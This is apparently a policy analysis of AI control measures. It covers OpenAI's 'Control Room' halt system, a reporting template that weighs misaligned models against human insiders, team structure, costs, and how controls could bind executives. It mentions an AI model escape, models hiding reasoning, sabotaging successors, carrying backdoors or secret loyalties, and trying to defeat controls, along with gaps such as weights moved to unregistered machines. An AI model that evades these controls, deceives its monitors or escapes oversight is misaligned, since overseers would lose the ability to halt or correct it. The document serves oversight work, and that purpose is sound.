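凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. The order to stop includes the job's identification number. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software rejects the request, and the model can do nothing further for that job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

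Two features make the system harder to evade. It works in the shared software that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into each experiment. And if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers, so disabling the control is not enough to keep a dangerous job running. The system already covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Public services have their own procedures for withdrawing a model.

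In the September escape, a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, but according to 日本時事新聞, stopping the job took about two and a half hours, despite the 30-minute rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The failed kill switch that TechSpot reported would explain at least some of the delay.

Control Room should remove most of the technical part of such a delay. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and in June the on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation, which a faster system would not have changed. The system also works only on jobs it tracks, so it can't stop a copy of the weights that an insider has moved to an unregistered machine. Stopping a model's output also doesn't reverse what its agents have already done, so in July responders would still have had to cancel the stolen credentials.

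### The same questions about people and models

OpenAI's documents mainly concern what models might do. Reviewers also need evidence about the employees who can change those models, and Delaney and colleagues offer a template that covers both. They wrote it for reports on the risks of internal use, and they consider means, motive and opportunity separately for a misbehaving model and a human insider.

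| | Misbehaving model | Human insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of research, coding and hacking ability, and of whether the model can hide its reasoning | How much an internal model adds to what public models can do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Honeypots, cases of cheating, inspection of internals | Background checks, breaches of security rules, number of people flagged as a concern |
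| Opportunity | The model's permissions, and tests in which deliberately misaligned models try to defeat the controls | Number of people at each level of access, approval rules, simulated insider attacks |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the ability to cause harm to weaken as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are most convincing when someone regularly tests the controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues think that, in the long run, evidence about motive will matter most for models, because a highly capable model with broad access may have both the means and the opportunity to do damage.

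This is less clearly true of people. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class screening cannot eliminate insider threats, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. A developer cannot inspect an employee's thoughts or run the same employee through a thousand tests, so limits on opportunity will probably remain the main protection against human insiders. The same access list can serve both halves of the report, because a password that lets an engineer change the training data may also be available to an AI agent working for that engineer.

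The template covers any system that poses more risk than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained with a new method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a new system or a serious incident undermines the existing safety case, the developer should update its report within 14 days. Otherwise it should do so every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

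These triggers would miss some kinds of tampering. Delaney and colleagues count a system prompt update as a minor change that does not by itself require a report, yet both Grok incidents in early 2025 resulted from prompt changes. Like the companies' own frameworks, the template could also miss a backdoor that left the model's abilities unchanged. The report therefore can't replace a routine check on every release, and is better suited to showing a regulator whether those checks exist and how often they fail.

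Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send the details about insiders to regulators in a separate, confidential annex, because describing the controls could help someone get around them. They consider the part about models more suitable for a public summary. This is sensible, but public readers will see only half of an argument whose parts depend on each other. A claim that a model has never tried to sabotage its successor is much less reassuring if 300 people could have edited the logs, and only the regulator would know that number. At least one official would need to read the two documents together.

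The template also requires developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain what they have left out. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR explained that the model's limited abilities as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is not enough and that its value depends on whether regulators have the skills to assess the reports.

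### One joint team or two separate ones

A developer could put weight security and behavioural assurance under one head, with shared staff and a single set of records. Alternatively, it could keep two teams and require both to approve at certain decision points.

The scattered warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack are the best argument for a joint team. People who worked together every day would have been more likely to recognise the warnings as signs of a single problem. A joint team would also act faster, because one person could decide to stop a run without persuading another department. When a model behaves strangely, the same investigators could look for an intruder and a training fault at once.

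Weight security and alignment assurance require different skills. An engineer who can keep a foreign intelligence service out of a data centre may know little about designing a honeypot to test a model's behaviour, and few people are expert in both. The head of a joint team would probably come from one side and might neglect the other without realising it. Combining the teams also removes a source of disagreement, because a single leader under pressure to meet a launch date can relax the security requirements and the behavioural tests together. A dishonest member of a joint team might also be able to plant a backdoor and edit the results of the tests that should have found it.

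Separate teams protect against these failures only if each understands what it is approving. Two signatures add little protection if the security lead and the evaluators each assume the other has examined the data. Handovers also take time, and the June responders probably needed an evaluation researcher working beside them much more than they needed a form to send to one.

The better arrangement may depend on how quickly someone has to decide. For a planned release, a day's delay usually does little harm and an independent opinion is valuable, which favours separate teams with shared gates. For an alert, minutes matter and the facts are incomplete, so a joint on-call group with the power to stop the model makes more sense. OpenAI has moved towards this by having safety, security and research staff assess the most serious alerts together. Its governance also has elements of shared ownership.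 According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the people who can propose changes to the framework include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

This judgement relies heavily on one company's failures. It may also be unrealistic for a developer with only a dozen safety and security staff, who will have to share the work however the company is formally organised. Such a company could get some independence from outside assessors, like those OpenAI has invited in.

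### What the controls would cost

Delay would be the most visible drawback. If each of the five gates up to release approval added one working day for the second owner to review the evidence, a fine-tune that took a few hours to train would wait a working week. A company that wanted to release three fine-tunes a week would need 30 approvals a week, because each fine-tune needs two at every gate.

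The obvious remedy is to match the effort of review to the risk of the change. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers reuse recent test results that are still valid, and write short reports when little has changed. But someone has to decide which changes are small, and an insider would describe a harmful change as small. The company could put a random tenth of the minor changes through the full review. This would discourage repeated tampering, but an insider who needed only one harmful change would still have a nine in ten chance of avoiding that review.

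The extra computation is easier to estimate. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Repeating the tests for every compressed or modified version would take more computing power, though a company can limit this by serving fewer versions.

A halt system that stops everything when it fails also reduces availability. A fault in Control Room could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research, and so could an attacker who wanted only to cause disruption. Stopping everything is probably the right choice for research models, since they would otherwise keep running with no working way to halt them. A hospital that relied on a model might reasonably want a tested older version ready to take over instead.

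The largest burden may come from using the controls as intended. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and it has said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Executives who feel that pressure will have a strong reason to avoid another pause.

### Which controls would bind executives

An executive can defeat most internal gates by waiving the rule or replacing the person who enforces it. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, subject to a board committee's oversight. The November document does not fully specify the group's role at each stage. According to 日本時事新聞, the group may review decisions, which suggests it does not review all of them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if staff disagree, the group decides. Because the group consists of company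 leaders, management still makes the final decision.

Technical controls can make it harder to break the rules secretly. A chief executive could not keep a forbidden job running by having someone switch off Control Room, because that would stop the job. A chief executive also could not release an unreviewed model alone if the servers accepted only files with two signatures, one from someone the chief executive could not dismiss. The board committee could appoint that person. Staff could still obey an order to change the software on the servers, but several people would have to take part, and the change would leave a record. These controls are weaker against an executive who decides not to stop something, because no signature or halt system forces a company to act on a warning.

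If a developer includes its shared gates in the framework that SB 53 requires, an executive who skips one exposes the company to penalties. But the commitment may cover only some models. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around oversight, so a commitment there might not cover every experimental fine-tune. A regulator would also need to learn of the breach. The template's confidential annex would help a little by listing how many people have each kind of access, but it would count an executive who can override the controls like anyone else.

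The argument that pausing lets competitors get ahead would be weaker if the same rules bound them. In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

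Agreed limits of this kind would restrain executives who want to move too fast, but would do much less to stop one who wants to corrupt a model. OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of whether a model has reached a threshold, but a model with a secret loyalty could predict text as well as an honest one. To cover that case, the agreement would also have to require each developer to show an outsider which people changed the model, what they changed and which tests the resulting file passed.
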